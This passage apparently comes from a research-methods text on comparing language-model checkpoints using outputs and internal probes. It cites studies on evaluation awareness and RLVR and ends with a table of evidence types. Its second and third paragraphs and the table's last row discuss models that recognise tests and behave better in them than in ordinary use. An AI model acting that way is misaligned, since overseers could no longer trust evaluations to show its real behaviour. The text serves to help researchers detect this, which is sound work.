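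Internal measurements are of limited help in telling whether two checkpoints behave the same way. Identical weights would show that they do, but training changes the weights at every step, so two checkpoints almost always differ internally. It is hard to tell which of those differences would affect behaviour, and in what situations. Researchers can use a probe to find this out only for properties they thought to look for.

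A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Adding more test prompts doesn't help, because the model recognises those as tests too. The ability to recognise tests may itself develop during training. Harmful answers could then become rarer in tests without becoming rarer elsewhere, and the trajectory across checkpoints would look the same as if the model had improved.

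Asking a model whether it is being tested isn't a reliable check. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared probes with direct questions on the same 400 descriptions of test and deployment situations. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe separated the two kinds fairly well, ranking 79% of mixed pairs consistently (chance is 50%), while the model's own answers were right only 47.5% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 76% and 77%. The study compared finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how this ability develops over a training run. Finding the distinction inside a model also doesn't establish that the model acts on it. Still, when a probe can detect the situation but the model can't name it, researchers have a reason to compare the test results with behaviour in more realistic settings.

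### Which evidence to use

If the weights are available, the most informative design measures both outputs and internal states at the same checkpoints. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) does this for 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B Instruct on mathematics problems. It samples 32 answers per problem at every checkpoint and 256 at five of them, and uses probes to test whether arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted into correct solutions can be detected from the hidden states. If the model solved more problems on the first attempt but no more problems within 256 attempts, and the probe results stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that training had made existing abilities more reliable.

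| Question | Most useful evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would users notice a change? | Outputs | Internal changes may leave the answers as they were |
| Do different architectures develop in the same order? | Outputs | They all assign probabilities, but their internal parts differ |
| Did certain training data cause a change in behaviour? | Outputs from runs with and without the data | The mechanism isn't needed to establish the cause |
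| Has a known mechanism begun to form? | Internals | It may exist before it affects the answers |
| When did the model first have the information? | Both | Outputs can lag early in training, and a probe may find information that the model doesn't use |
| Which algorithm produces the answers? | Both | Researchers have to change the mechanism and measure the effect on the outputs |
| Do two checkpoints behave alike outside the tests? | Both, without certainty | Outputs cover only the sampled prompts, and internal differences are hard to interpret |
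| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Both, without certainty | A probe can suggest recognition, but only behaviour in other settings can show a difference |
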